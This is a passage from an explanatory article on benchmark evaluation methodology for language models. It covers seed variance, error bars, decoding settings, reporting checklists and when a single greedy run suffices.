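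|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The 10 to 15 point gains that the Open-RS developers had reported on several tests disappeared. Only DeepScaleR clearly kept its gain on both exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret smaller gains on the 2025 problems as a sign of overfitting to the older ones. Each exam has 30 problems, so the choice of questions could also explain some of the difference.

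Reporting only the best of several runs can produce a false gain. If runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best of ten is on average 7.4 points above the mean, nearly as much as DeepScaleR's real improvement.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They also recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. If the standard deviation across seeds is 4.8 points, the mean of ten seeds has a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaging over seeds doesn't reduce prompt variance, because all ten runs use the same prompt.

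Averaging over samples has since become common in research on mathematical reasoning. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) averages over 16 answers per problem (avg@16), sampled at temperature 0.6, because the AIME exams have only 30 problems each, so one greedy answer per problem gives "a very coarse, high-variance estimate". Averaging reduces the steps between possible scores from 3.3 points to 0.2, but it does not reduce the error from the choice of 30 problems.

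### What evaluators do now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials per question and calculating how many questions the test needs, but sets no minimum for either. It also tells evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that outputs still vary at temperature 0. It builds on a NIST draft that was open for comment until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

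The network treats prompts mainly as something to tune, since a score from a prompt that doesn't suit the model is a poor measure of what the model can do. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the other 20% to 30% for the final test, so that tuning doesn't inflate the score. That leaves 100 to 150 test questions from MATH-500, but only six to nine from AIME. A small benchmark therefore can't support much tuning unless the evaluator tunes on other questions, such as those from older exams.

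Two independent evaluators handle sampling differently. Artificial Analysis fixes the temperature by type of model, while Epoch AI keeps each developer's default and averages repeated runs. Many published error bars reflect only the variation between repeated runs. According to Messing, this is true of error bars from Vals AI and those in OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its models. OpenAI warns in those cards that this method can make the intervals too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

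Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on the command line, shows the difference this can make. Its leaderboard lists 17 models with intervals based on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing recalculated them to include the choice of tasks and the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, and all 16 pairs overlapped. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but they do show that the ranking is uncertain.)

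Readers often can't find out which settings an evaluator used. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the token limit for 95.6%. Some of these settings may appear in documents that the collection doesn't cover. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported a result, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers none. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

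### What a report has to state

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none could be fully reproduced. The paper recommends reporting model versions, settings, prompts and logs, and including an open model, because others can still run it after a company withdraws a proprietary one.

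For a benchmark score, the following details let others repeat the test and judge the result:

- The exact model version, the provider and the date.
- The full text of every prompt, including the chat template and any worked examples, and how the evaluator chose the prompts.
- The decoding rule, with temperature, top-p, top-k and any repetition penalty. For beam search, this includes the width, the length correction, the stopping rule and whether sampling was on. If a service ignores or rejects a setting, the report should say so.
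- The reasoning effort, the token limit and the share of answers that reached the limit. A high share suggests loops or a limit that is too low.
- The number of questions, prompts and samples per prompt, with the seeds.
- The software version, processor type, number format and batch size, and whether a deterministic mode was on. Users of hosted models can't know most of this and should say that too.
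- The rules for extracting and marking answers, and how many responses had no usable answer.
- The marks for each question, which allow others to make paired comparisons.
- What the error bars cover, such as random draws, prompts or the choice of questions.

Papers should state what the ± in a score means, because the 4.8 in "28.7 ± 4.8" could be a standard deviation between runs, a standard error or a 95% margin. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 4.8, the standard error from sampling is 1.5 and the 95% margin is about 3.

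### When one greedy run is enough

A single run is enough to measure a model's accuracy with greedy decoding on one fixed prompt and a fixed set of questions if the model runs in a tested deterministic mode, because another run would return the same answers. If the evaluator wants to generalise to new questions, the score still has sampling error from the choice of questions.

It also takes little computation to use it to check that a prompt, token limit and marking script work, or to see which answers change after a software update. It can be enough for a comparison when the difference is much larger than the likely errors. For example, none of the prompt or rounding effects that Jang and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues measured for ordinary models would erase a 20-point gap between two such models on GSM8K.

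One greedy run isn't enough to rank models a few points apart, to estimate typical accuracy across prompts, or to measure a reasoning model that loops under greedy decoding but will normally run at temperature 0.6. To estimate typical greedy accuracy, an evaluator can run each of several prompts once. Eight prompts run this way take an eighth as much compute as 64 samples of one prompt, and they show how much the score varies with wording.
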